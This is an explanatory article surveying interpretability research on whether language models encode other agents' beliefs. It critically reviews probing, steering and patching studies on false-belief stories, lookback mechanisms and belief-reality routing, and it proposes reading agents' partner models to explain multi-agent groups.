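# How language models represent the beliefs and intentions of other agents, and what that reveals about groups of them

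## Basic notions: activations, probes, beliefs about others, and groups of agents

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. Much of the text it predicts is about people who know different things, and a model that bargains, plays cards or shares a job with other programs deals with partners whose knowledge differs from its own. Researchers have looked inside these models for information about what other parties believe and want, and have found some that they can read and alter. Two separate questions are how far that information affects what a model does, and whether readings from each model in a group working together could explain what the whole group does.

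### Inside a single model

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises that list in steps called layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The model's prediction of the next word depends only on the last layer's list for "in", so that list must contain everything the model needs to make "Louisiana" probable and "banana" improbable.

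In each layer, attention first copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "Orleans" comes to reflect the "New" in front of it. A layer has many attention heads, which do this copying in parallel and can each draw on different earlier tokens. A small neural network then transforms the list at each token separately. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position (or inside one head there). After the last layer, ordinary software picks one token, usually a probable one, and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token. A 300-word answer takes several hundred rounds.

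### Probing, steering and patching

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from activations. The usual linear kind computes p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the activation, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. For example, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, short stories, each followed by a statement. They trained a probe on each attention head's activations to predict whether the story's main character would believe the statement.

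A probe that succeeds on stories outside its training set shows that the information is *decodable*, meaning that a simple formula can extract it. The model may not use that information, and the probe may have found something other than what its label names. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that other researchers had built to tell true sentences from false ones. It was right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, about what guessing gives. The probe had detected something that happened to correlate with truth in the original sentences.

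*Steering* means adding a chosen vector to the activations during a run to see how the output changes. Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral along a direction that their probes associated with "the character holds this true, but it is false". Accuracy on questions about mistaken characters rose from 0.33 to 0.66, while a random vector left it at 0.33. Steering can therefore show that a direction causally affects the model's answers. But on stories where the character was not mistaken, the same vector lowered accuracy from 0.95 to 0.85, so it seems partly to have biased the model towards "mistaken" answers regardless of the story.

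*Patching* replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another, to find which of them cause an output. Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, recorded a model's activations just after it read a message from another model. They then removed or scrambled the message, reran the model, and put the recorded activations back in. On a set of question-answering problems, this reproduced over 96% of the answer changes the original message had caused, in both Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Activation changes taken from a different message still reproduced 41% and 55%, respectively, so a recovery rate means little without such a comparison. Patching can show that certain activations are enough to produce an effect, but finding out what they encode takes probes and further tests.

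### Beliefs about someone else

The standard test of whether a person can represent another's belief uses a story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Ann moves it to a box. The listener is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Leslie (1994) summarizes many studies in which children understand the scenario by about the age of four, while younger children tend to name the place where the marble really is. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told stories of this kind to children aged three to nine. Their 1983 abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, says that the child must represent the other person's belief as wrong relative to what the child knows. A *false belief* is one that the rest of the story shows to be untrue.

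Zhu and colleagues gave a language model a story about a barista called Noor. She fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she does not. Each version has two statements, and each statement has two labels.

| Version | Statement: the pitcher contains… | True in the story | Noor holds it true |
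|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | no | no |
| Noor does not see it | almond milk | yes | no |
| Noor does not see it | oat milk | no | yes |

The two label columns agree in the top half of the table and disagree in the bottom half. If the four cases are equally common, a probe that detects only what is in the pitcher would match Noor's column half the time, which is chance level. Without the false-belief versions, the columns would be identical, and we couldn't tell a probe for Noor's belief from a probe for the pitcher's contents.

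The table leaves out the model's version of the facts. Zhu and colleagues treat a successful probe for the "true in the story" label as a reading of the model's own belief, which is reasonable as long as the model has followed the story. But if it missed the sentence about the swap, it would represent the pitcher as still holding oat milk. Asked what the unknowing Noor believes, it would then correctly answer "oat milk" without representing her as mistaken. So we need to distinguish the fact, the model's version of the fact, and the character's belief as the model represents it.

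Beliefs also differ from goals and intentions. Noor believes that the pitcher holds oat milk, her goal is to give the customer what he ordered, and her intention is to pour from this pitcher. If someone tells her about the swap, she drops the belief and the intention but keeps the goal. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which organise what a person does over time and with others. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) gives a formal version for artificial agents. It specifies when an agent may drop a goal, and therefore how committed the agent is to that goal, and derives intention from this commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention begins with three uses of the word, including the intention with which someone is acting now, but a partner or opponent mostly needs to know an agent's intentions for the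 future, because they help predict its moves.

A *nested belief* is a belief about a belief, as in the title of a study of children aged five to ten, *John thinks that Mary thinks that…*. Suppose that Sally looks back through the window as she leaves and sees Ann move the marble, and that Ann does not notice. Sally now has a true belief about where the marble is, but Ann falsely believes that Sally thinks it is still in its old place. If Ann plans a surprise that depends on Sally not knowing, it will fail.

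### What it means to say that a model believes something

Some critics hold that a language model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and that humans track the truth some of the time as a by-product. They treat whether a given model tracks the truth as an empirical question and are open to finding that it does not.

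"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four tests for calling an internal representation belief-like. *Accuracy* means that a probe's readings are mostly correct on questions the model should know the answer to. *Coherence* means that the reading stays the same when a sentence is reworded and flips when it is negated. *Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across subjects, so a probe fitted to sentences about cities also works for numbers. *Use* means that the representation affects the model's output, which researchers test by altering the representation and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly. A representation can meet each test to varying degrees. There is already some evidence against uniformity, because the direction that marks truth seems to differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

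When researchers write that a model "believes" something, or "represents Noor as believing" something, their modest claim is that the information can be decoded from the model's activations and affects what the model does. The tests do not concern experience. Herrmann and Levinstein were writing about a model's own beliefs about the world, so the tests need adjusting for beliefs about others. A representation of Noor's belief is accurate when it matches what Noor would think, even if Noor is wrong.

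### Groups of agents

AI developers use "agent" to mean a language model that uses tools in a loop. It searches the web, runs code or writes to a file, then reads the result and decides what to do next. A group of agents is many separate runs of one or more models that exchange text. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such group. A lead agent plans a search and starts several subagents, each with its own instructions, tools and context (the text the model takes as input). The subagents search in parallel and send back condensed findings. A complex question may take more than ten subagents, and such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat.

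Agents in a system like this do not share activations; only the text one agent writes reaches the others. Anything in only one agent's context, such as a secret instruction or a hidden card, is therefore *private information*, and agents can hold false beliefs about one another, just as Sally does about the marble.

Engineers often draw such a group as a graph. In the kind surveyed in *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (2025), each node is a whole agent and each edge is an interaction between two agents. These graphs help engineers decide which agents should communicate, but they leave out what happens inside each agent. A *joint computational graph* would be a single causal graph containing the internal computations of every call that every agent makes, linked by the messages and tool results that pass between calls. With a complete one, a researcher could start from a bad group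 decision and trace its causes back through one agent's attention heads to the message it had read, and then to the activations of the agent that wrote the message.

### Why the joint graph is hard to build

The parts of such a graph exist for single models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced a method that breaks a model's computation into interpretable features and draws arrows showing how strongly each feature drives the next. One graph explains one output token on one prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, and a graph pruned to its most influential parts often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The method also holds attention fixed, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this made their graphs "essentially useless". This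 gap matters for groups because an agent takes in a partner's message through attention.

Tracing a group of agents would also take a lot of computing time. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on a single high-end H100 graphics processor. If ten agents write 1,000 tokens each, and every token needs its own graph at that speed, the graphs would take about 139 days of processor time, not counting the work of joining them together. Even for a single model, the method in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) saves computation by tracing only selected tokens of the model's reasoning. Still, computing time may be the easiest of the obstacles to overcome. The technique in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) finds a circuit,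 meaning the part of the computation that matters for one output, from a single run of the model, with no substitute model and no patching.

Faster tracing would not remove the sampling step between calls. A sender's activations fix only the probabilities of its possible messages, and software then picks the actual tokens, with an element of chance. To say how an activation h in the sender affects an answer a by the receiver, one has to add up over every message m that the sender might have written:

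p(a | h) = Σₘ p(m | h) · p(a | m)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token messages, too many to trace. Researchers would instead have to estimate the sum over messages by rerunning the sender many times, and each rerun may start a different conversation. Anthropic's engineers saw their agents behave differently across runs with identical prompts, so a graph of one run describes only that run.

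Some steps don't involve a neural network, as when a search engine returns pages, a program crashes, or a scheduler cuts off a context that has grown too long. These steps have causes and effects but no activations, so a joint graph would need another kind of node for them.

In *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) think researchers should nevertheless trace mechanisms across agents. They argue that failures such as groupthink arise from information flowing between agents, so examining the agents in isolation can't explain them. They propose a research agenda but report no experiments, and they concede that scaling the analysis to large populations is computationally demanding. Meng and colleagues have done a small part of this work by following one message at a time into the agent that received it.

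### The proposal: read the partner models

The equation above also suggests that we can look in an agent's own activations for what it has picked up about another agent. If agents are joined only by text, the sender's activations influence the receiver only through that text. Everything the receiver picks up about the sender must pass through the receiver's own activations, and some of it may be decodable there. A *partner model* is what an agent's activations encode about the beliefs, goals or likely actions of another agent it is dealing with. As a precedent in simpler systems, *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) had small recurrent networks cook soup with a variety of partners in the game Overcooked, and used linear probes to test whether a partner's speed or competence was decodable from a network's memory.

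Under the proposal tested here, researchers would use probes to read each agent's model of its partners, check by steering or patching that the agent acts on that model, and explain the group's behaviour from the combined readings, without building the joint graph. This can work only if the readings are accurate, agents act on what they encode, and every important part of the group's behaviour is captured in at least one member's model of the others.

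## Evidence that another's belief can be read from activations

Probes have some success at reading characters' beliefs in short stories. Stories are the easiest place to test this because the writer decides what each character has seen, and so what each one should believe. If probes failed even there, we could already reject the proposal to explain groups through partner models. But probes read the facts of a story far better than they read a character's mistaken beliefs about those facts, and part of what looks like a reading of belief could be something simpler.

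### One probe for each attention head

Zhu and colleagues took their stories from BigToM, a collection that Kanishk Gandhi and others published in 2023. Every story follows the same template. The main character wants something and finds things in a certain state, an event changes that state, and a closing sentence states whether the character noticed. The collection includes the story of Noor's milk pitcher, one in which a monkey strips a farmer's mango branch, and one in which a power cut turns off a teacher's projector. Zhu's team recorded each head's activation at the last token of a story and its statement, without asking the model a question. Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each label needed 1,024 probes.

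Probes easily predicted the label for an all-knowing reader ("true in the story"). Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the best head's probe was right 97.8% of the time and the tenth best 97.1%. Heads whose probes predicted this label well appeared almost everywhere after the first few layers.

Probes on most heads predicted the main character's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did better. The best head passed 80% accuracy in the main run. Over 100 splits of the data, the highest average for any head was 78.3%, and the top ten heads were all in layer 10. The head with the highest average scored 80.7% on stories where the character was right and 76.2% on stories where she was mistaken, so its probe was not simply detecting what was true in the story.

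Zhu and colleagues also trained a single probe on each head to predict both whether a claim is true or false in the story and whether the character believes it is true or false, which gives four classes. The best head reached 79.0% accuracy. The fair baseline is about 50%, not the 25% expected from random guessing, because the facts are almost perfectly decodable and a probe could reach about 50% by decoding them and guessing Noor's belief at random.

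### Bigger models, different wording, video

Mistral-7B and the other model in that study, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, are both small and fine-tuned (trained further) to follow instructions and chat. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) ran the same stories through 12 models from two families, Pythia and Llama-2, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters (learned weights). They applied their probes to the full list of numbers at each layer instead of to single heads.

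Probes could decode the facts of the story from every model, even the 70-million-parameter Pythia, with 95% accuracy. Their accuracy on the character's belief varied much more between models. It was around 80% on Llama-2-13B but only about 60% on Pythia-12B, which is nearly the same size. Llama-2 was trained on almost seven times as much text, which Bortoletto and colleagues think explains the gap. Fine-tuning helped small models a lot, adding up to 29 points for Llama-2-7B and 26 for Pythia-6.9B, which put them level with or ahead of untuned models twice their size. It added almost nothing for Llama-2-70B.

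Wording mattered more than it should have. The researchers tried four changes to the prompt that left the right answer alone:

- ten random tokens in front of the statement
- a second statement, borrowed from an unrelated story
- a note that the statement refers to the end of the story
- an extra sentence giving the character's initial belief

Only the extra sentence about the initial belief helped. The other three generally lowered accuracy on the character's belief, even the note about timing, which should have removed an ambiguity. Accuracy on the facts stayed around 95% or higher throughout. A probe's reading from one phrasing may therefore not carry over to another, which is a problem for using probes on free-form messages between agents.

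*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that take in video. It uses 1,296 short clips in which two coloured triangles move around a grid with three rooms. The white triangle enters the red room while the yellow one watches. The yellow one then goes into the green room and either leaves the door open or closes it, and the white one moves to the purple room. The question is where the yellow triangle believes the white one is. In LLaVA-Next-Video-7B, many heads from the middle layers to the last supported accurate probes. For the stories with a closed door, however, the "correct" training examples showed the scene from the character's own viewpoint, with everything beyond the door hidden, while the "incorrect" ones showed the whole scene. A probe could tell these apart by whether part of the picture was missing, so I would put less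 weight on this result than on the text studies, where the story and the statement are the only input.

### What else the probe might be reading

Suppose a probe detects only whether Noor saw the swap. The table below pairs four versions of her story with the same statement, "The pitcher contains almond milk".

| Story | True in the story | Noor holds it true | Noor saw the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
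| Noor sees the coworker swap the milk | yes | yes | yes |
| Noor does not see the swap | yes | no | no |
| Noor does not see the swap, but the coworker tells her about it | yes | yes | no |
| Noor sees the swap, and the coworker later claims, falsely, to have put the oat milk back | yes | no | yes |

BigToM has only stories like those in the top two rows, where the last two columns match. On those stories, a probe for whether Noor saw the swap would get a perfect score as a probe for her belief. The two stories in which the coworker talks to her would show that the probe doesn't track her belief, because it would be wrong on both.

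Zhu and colleagues guard against the crudest form of this problem by pairing every story with both statements, almond and oat. A probe that only has information about whether Noor saw the swap can't choose between the two, so it scores 50%. But if the probe also has information about whether the statement is true, which nearly any head can supply, a simple rule works again. If Noor saw the swap, her belief matches the facts, and if she didn't, her belief is the opposite. This rule is right in every BigToM case without representing what Noor thinks, but it fails once the coworker talks to her.

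A linear probe can't apply that rule on its own, and the reason is worth going through. Let s be 1 if Noor saw the swap and 0 if not, and let t be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Noor holds the statement true exactly when s and t are equal. The probe needs weights that make w₁s + w₂t + b positive when s and t are equal, and negative when they differ. Adding up the two equal cases gives

w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0

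and adding up the two unequal cases gives

w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0

A linear probe that receives s and t separately gets at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. If it does better, the model must have already combined s and t.

Zhu and colleagues used 75% as the threshold in their significance tests. All ten of their best heads exceeded it, but the best did so by only 3.3 percentage points. Llama-2-13B's result, around 80%, is a little further above it. I take this as real but modest evidence that these models compute something closer to "what Noor would say is in the pitcher" than to "did Noor see it".

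The four-way probe scored higher relative to guessing, but it is weaker evidence. Its four classes match the four combinations of s and t, so a linear four-way classifier can distinguish them even if the activations only encode s and t separately. The probe could therefore reach 79% without the model having combined the two. The direction for "she holds it true, but it is false", which raised Mistral's score in the steering experiment, could be little more than the sum of the directions for "she did not notice" and "the statement is false".

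The probe might also be learning the task by itself. The largest probe that Bortoletto and colleagues trained had more than 16,000 parameters, enough to fit accidental patterns in a small set of stories. They ran two controls. In the first, they trained new probes on randomly shuffled labels, and these scored at chance. In the second, they reduced each activation to between 2 and 1,000 of the directions along which activations vary most, and found that a small number of directions usually recovered most of the accuracy. These controls make overfitting an unlikely explanation, but they don't address the problem in the table, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to the sentence about what Noor saw as well as their link to her belief.

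Comparing models is a better way to check whether the model or the probe works out the belief. Pythia-12B and Llama-2-13B both compute 5,120 numbers per token, so their probes had the same number of weights. The probes also trained on the same stories, yet those for one model reached 60% and those for the other reached 80%. If the probe were working out Noor's belief by itself, the choice of model should hardly matter. I would not extend this argument to another probe that Zhu and colleagues tried, a small neural network with a hidden layer of 256 units. It beat the linear probes, but such a network can compute "s equals t" on its own, so the improvement may come from the probe rather than from Mistral.

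The stories in ToMi, an older test set, don't say whether a character noticed a change. In one item, Evelyn leaves the cellar and Owen then moves the belt from the bathtub to an envelope. The heads that gave accurate probes on BigToM also tended to do so on ToMi, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two sets of accuracies. This is evidence that the probes don't depend on the words "does not see", but they could still be tracking whether the character was present when the change happened.

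### Steering the answers

To steer Mistral, Zhu and colleagues chose its 16 best attention heads and, for each new token, shifted their activations along a chosen direction by a multiple of the usual spread in that direction. A direction from the four-way probe doubled Mistral's accuracy on mistaken characters. The direction from the probe for the character's belief alone had no effect, and pushing away from "true in the story" raised accuracy only to 0.49. This ranking is a bit surprising if the character's belief drives the answer. The researchers suggest that the model's strong signal for the facts overwhelms its weak one for the character's belief.

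The four-way direction had little effect outside stories. Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 57.5 to 57.7. The direction also improved accuracy on questions other than those used to find it. Accuracy rose from 30% to 40% on questions about what a mistaken character would do next, and from 63.8% to 71.0% on ToMi questions about mistaken characters.

Bortoletto and colleagues steered models without training a probe. For each layer, they took the average difference between the activations for a story with a positive ending, such as the true belief, and the same story with a negative one. They then added that difference to the activations while the model answered. For Llama-2-70B this takes 80 vectors, whereas the method that trains one probe per attention head needs 5,120 probes.

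Higher accuracy on mistaken characters could come from better reasoning or from the bias towards "mistaken" answers that Mistral showed under steering. The useful measure is the share of stories that the model gets right in both versions, when the character noticed the change and when she didn't.

| Study | Model | Character noticed, before → after | Character mistaken, before → after | Both right, before → after |
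|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 95 → 85% | 33 → 66% | 31 → 58% |
| Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek-7B | 73 → 63% | 47 → 74% | 37 → 38% |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | 52 → 85% | 44 → 88% | 35 → 66% |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-chat | 84 → 97% | 56 → 94% | 47 → 91% |
| Li and colleagues | LLaVA-Next-Video-7B | 53 → 64% | 43 → 52% | 1 → 22% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | 27 → 60% | 97 → 97% | 24 → 31% |

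Mistral improved by this measure, but DeepSeek didn't. After steering, DeepSeek got exactly one version right in about 61% of stories, which happens when a model names the same belief whether or not the character noticed. Steering had mostly made DeepSeek more likely to say a character was mistaken.

Part of Mistral's improvement also has nothing to do with belief. In several of the corrected answers that Zhu and colleagues show, the model had stated the right belief before steering but chosen the wrong letter. Asked about Juan, a cook whose tomatoes a cat has crushed, unsteered Mistral picked option b, "crushed", and then wrote that Juan believes the tomatoes are ripe and perfect. The grader marked it wrong. Llama-2-7B had a similar problem. Before steering, it scored exactly 44% on every measure that Bortoletto and colleagues report for it, so it seems to have chosen answers by position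 and ignored the story.

Some rows of the table can't come from a single run. Llama-2-13B is listed as right on 85% of one version and 88% of the other, so it must be right on both for at least 73% of stories, but the table gives 66%. For Qwen2-VL the minimum would be about 58%, and Li and colleagues report 31%. I suspect each column shows the result from whichever steering strength or layer worked best for that column, which would make the gains look larger than any one setting would produce.

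The Llama vectors also improved answers about characters who were not mistaken, by 13 points for Llama-2-13B-chat. Bortoletto and colleagues interpret their vectors as the direction for taking another agent's perspective. But a vector made by subtracting bad endings from good ones could also contain a general tendency to pick the better answer, which would explain the gains on both kinds of story at least as well.

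### Word patterns and the sceptical reading

Sceptics suspect that language models get false-belief questions right by following word patterns. Two 2026 studies tested this on the models' own outputs, without probes. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open-weight models 192 passages in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. Each passage stops just before naming the location, and the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the old and new locations.

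Only 14 of the 41 models reliably shifted their probabilities with what the character knew. The best model's accuracy was 74.5% and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people. Size was the only property that predicted accuracy, which rose by about 8 points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

Models leaned more towards the old, wrong location when the sentence read "John thinks the book is in the" than when it read "John looks for the book in the". People showed the same shift, and its size fell in the middle of the models' range. Language statistics could therefore account for this effect in people too, but not for how well people tracked what the character knew, which they did better than every model in the sample.

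Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tracked the ability through training by testing saved copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia models on the same passages. Pythia models stayed at chance whatever their size. OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters rose above chance, but only late in training. OLMo 2 13B learned simpler things first, such as where the object was at the end of the story.

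During that first stage of training, though, OLMo 2 13B passed the false-belief passages only when they used the word "thinks", and did worse than chance when they used "looks for". Some of its gains on mistaken characters coincided with sudden losses on characters who had seen everything. Later fine-tuning improved its performance on the "looks for" passages but did not remove the effect of "thinks".

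The most damaging test concerned the character who moves the object, who always knows where it is. When Marta has moved the wine from the garage to the fridge and the passage ends "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the answer should be the fridge, but OLMo 2 13B favoured the garage. It also shifted towards the garage when the other character was mistaken, although the question was not about him. And it could not reliably identify who had put the object in its first location, which it would presumably need to do to track which character holds which belief.

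The word "thinks" can't explain the probe results, because Zhu and colleagues used plain statements such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", in the same form for every story. Poor outputs don't rule out good representations. Unsteered Mistral answered a third of the questions about mistaken characters correctly, while a probe on its best attention head got three quarters of such cases right. The two lines of evidence do agree on which models are weak, and Pythia did badly on both. Bortoletto and colleagues note that Pythia's public training data contain no BigToM stories, so its results are the hardest to attribute to memorization. Llama-2 came out after BigToM, so memorization may have contributed to the best scores.

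All the probed models are old and most are small. The largest, Llama-2-70B, dates from 2023. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 already answered 98% of questions about mistaken characters' beliefs correctly, but only 53% when it had to infer the belief from what the character did. A larger model's high score on mistaken characters can also mislead. On Li and colleagues' grid stories, GPT-4o with video and text answered correctly for every mistaken character but for only 6% of the others, so it seems to have assumed that everyone was mistaken.

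Marta's case would also make an easy test for the probes. A researcher could retell the Noor story with the coworker as the main character, keep the sentence about what Noor saw, and apply the probe that worked on Noor. Because the coworker swapped the milk, the probe should indicate that she believes the pitcher holds almond milk, whether or not Noor saw the swap. If the reading changes with what Noor saw, the probe was never tracking the main character's belief.

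## How a language model keeps a character's belief apart from the facts

Probes can recover a character's belief from a model's activations, but they don't show how the model works that belief out, or why the facts of the story don't overwrite it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used patching to follow a belief from the words of a story to the model's answer. Its most detailed experiments were on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 80 layers.

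### One story, step by step

In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt states that characters have beliefs only about what they do or see, and that the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. It ends with a question, such as what Carla believes the cup contains.

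The story comes before the question, so the model processes the story without information about which belief it will need. Prakash and colleagues found that it labels the items in the story with numbers and uses the numbers to find the right item later, which they call a *lookback*. It works like a cloakroom, where the attendant pins a number to a coat, gives the owner a ticket with the same number, and later uses the ticket to find the coat. The number on the coat is the *address*, the ticket is the *pointer* and the coat is the *payload*. In the model, attention compares the pointer at a later token with the addresses at earlier tokens and copies the payload from the token that matches.

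For the question about Carla and the cup, the steps are:

1. Each character, container and drink gets an *ordering ID*, which encodes whether it came first or second among things of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer get 1. Carla, the cup and the coffee get 2.
2. Attention copies the IDs of the character and the container to the token for the drink. The activation at "coffee" then holds the address "character 2, container 2" and, next to it, the payload "drink 2".
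3. The question mentions Carla and the cup. Their IDs travel through those two words to the last token of the prompt, where they form the pointer "character 2, container 2".
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and attention brings back "drink 2". Prakash and colleagues call this the *binding lookback*. The model has now located the answer but has not yet retrieved the word.
5. "Drink 2" becomes a new pointer. It matches the same ID at "coffee", and attention brings back the word itself. This is the *answer lookback*.

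When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown". The pointer is "character 1, container 2", and neither drink has that pair of numbers, so the model doesn't need a separate record of Bob's ignorance.

### Patching each step

Prakash and colleagues tested each step on 80 pairs of stories, using only stories the model answered correctly. In a typical pair, the second story reverses the order, so Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, but the question is the same. They copied the activation at the last token of the second run into the first, one layer at a time, and checked the model's answer.

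Copying the last token's activation from the second story into the first after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the token held the word itself. Copying it anywhere between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is not the right answer to either prompt. The copied activation must have carried something like "drink 1", which means tea in the second story but beer in the first. A patch that merely disturbed the model could also have occasionally produced "beer", the only other drink in the story, but the effect was consistent across all of these layers.

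| Activations copied from the paired run | Layers where the answer changed as predicted | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the characters and containers, with the drink tokens held fixed | 20–34 | coffee → beer |
| Tokens for the two drinks, exchanged | 33–38 | coffee → beer |
| Last token | 34–52 | coffee → beer |
| Last token | after 56 | coffee → tea |

In the top row, the researchers held the drink tokens fixed. When they did not, the patch had little effect on the answer. The lookback account predicts this, because the new IDs then reach both the address and the pointer, and the two still match. The result would be hard to explain if the patch worked by simply confusing the model.

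Prakash and colleagues state only one exact success rate, the 80 out of 80. For the other steps, they plot the success rate at each layer and give the range of layers where it is high.

### When Bob can see Carla

Some stories add two sentences: "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob should now believe the cup contains coffee. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model creates a *visibility ID* at the sentence about Bob observing Carla and copies it to later tokens. A third lookback uses that copy to retrieve information about Carla, which lets the model answer as if Bob knew what she knows.

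To test this, the researchers paired stories in which the character can see the other's actions with stories in which he can't. Copying the visibility sentence's activations from the first kind into the second changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink at layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations of the question and answer tokens did so only after layer 31. Copying both sets together worked at every layer from 10 onwards, including layers 24 to 31, where neither worked alone. During those layers, the two sets have to match, like a coat's number and its cloakroom ticket, so changing only one fails.

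Prakash and colleagues think the visibility lookback retrieves Carla's ordering ID, but this is less certain. When they blocked the visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, the patches worked less well, so the visibility sentence does collect some information from the earlier ones. Stories with two characters aren't enough to determine exactly what it collects.

### Other models, and characters who are mistaken

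Most smaller models can't do the task reliably. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 72% of the questions right without visibility sentences and 31% with them. Prakash and colleagues therefore studied three models that scored above 80% on both kinds of story. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 95% without visibility sentences and 92% with them, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct 88% and 97%, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 96% and 91%. They conclude that all three use the same mechanism, but they only had the resources to patch whole activations in the 405B model and Qwen. In Llama-3-70B they also patched small sets of directions within the activations, which gives a more precise idea of what information the activations carry.

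The restaurant stories also never include a mistaken character, the case that matters most for false belief. Bob and Carla handle different containers and nobody changes a drink afterwards, so each character is either right or ignorant. The evidence on mistaken characters comes from a smaller set of experiments with Llama-3-70B on BigToM, the collection with the story of Noor's milk pitcher. In these experiments, a patch at the last token switched the answer from almond milk to oat milk at layers 33 to 51, almost the same range as in the restaurant stories. But the directions that encoded the pointer were very different in the two sets of stories, so a probe that reads the pointer in one set may fail in the other, even if the model computes the answer in the same way.

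Models also have trouble with stories that have more characters. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models succeeded when nobody could see anyone else, but none was consistently right when the story described who could see whom.

Numbering by order may also matter less in longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes an alternative in which the model forms a pointer to a word, attention copies the pointer to the word's partner, and the model retrieves it when a question mentions the partner. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models combine at least three ways of binding, and that order works best near the beginning and end of a text. A story with two characters therefore favours numbering by order, because each character comes either first or last.

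### A slot for the value, a router for the question

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested language models on prompts in which a character's belief contradicts the facts. A typical prompt begins "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It then continues with either "Anna thinks the cup is", which the model should complete with "blue", or "In fact the cup is", which it should complete with "red". Their patching experiments used Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

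The patching copied only part of an activation from one run to another. A search procedure found a few directions in the activation such that copying only the part along them changed the answer in the intended way. For example, one search used two prompts that gave Anna different beliefs about a colour, and looked for the directions that would change the answer from "blue" to "red". These directions are called the *value slot*.

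They then tested whether the slot is specific to Anna's belief. They found the directions using questions about belief and applied the swap to questions about reality, and then did the reverse. The swap worked 95% as well as on the original type of question in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% as well in Mistral-7B and 87% as well in OLMo-2-7B. So the slot encodes a colour without marking whether it is the real one or the one someone believes is real.

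The choice between the two depends on activations at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues found them by copying a small part of the final activation from a separate text, such as one in which Ben believes that a hat is green, into a prompt about Anna's cup that would normally produce the real colour, red. In every test, all three models then gave the believed colour from the prompt, in this case "blue". If the copied part had carried a colour, they would have answered "green". A similar part taken from a text about reality switched the answer from the believed colour to the real one, again in every test. Steele and colleagues call these parts *routers*, and *routing* means selecting which of the stored values the model reads out.

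The belief router and the reality router are separate sets of directions, and using one in place of the other recovered less than 30% of the effect. In ordinary runs, removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router cut its accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

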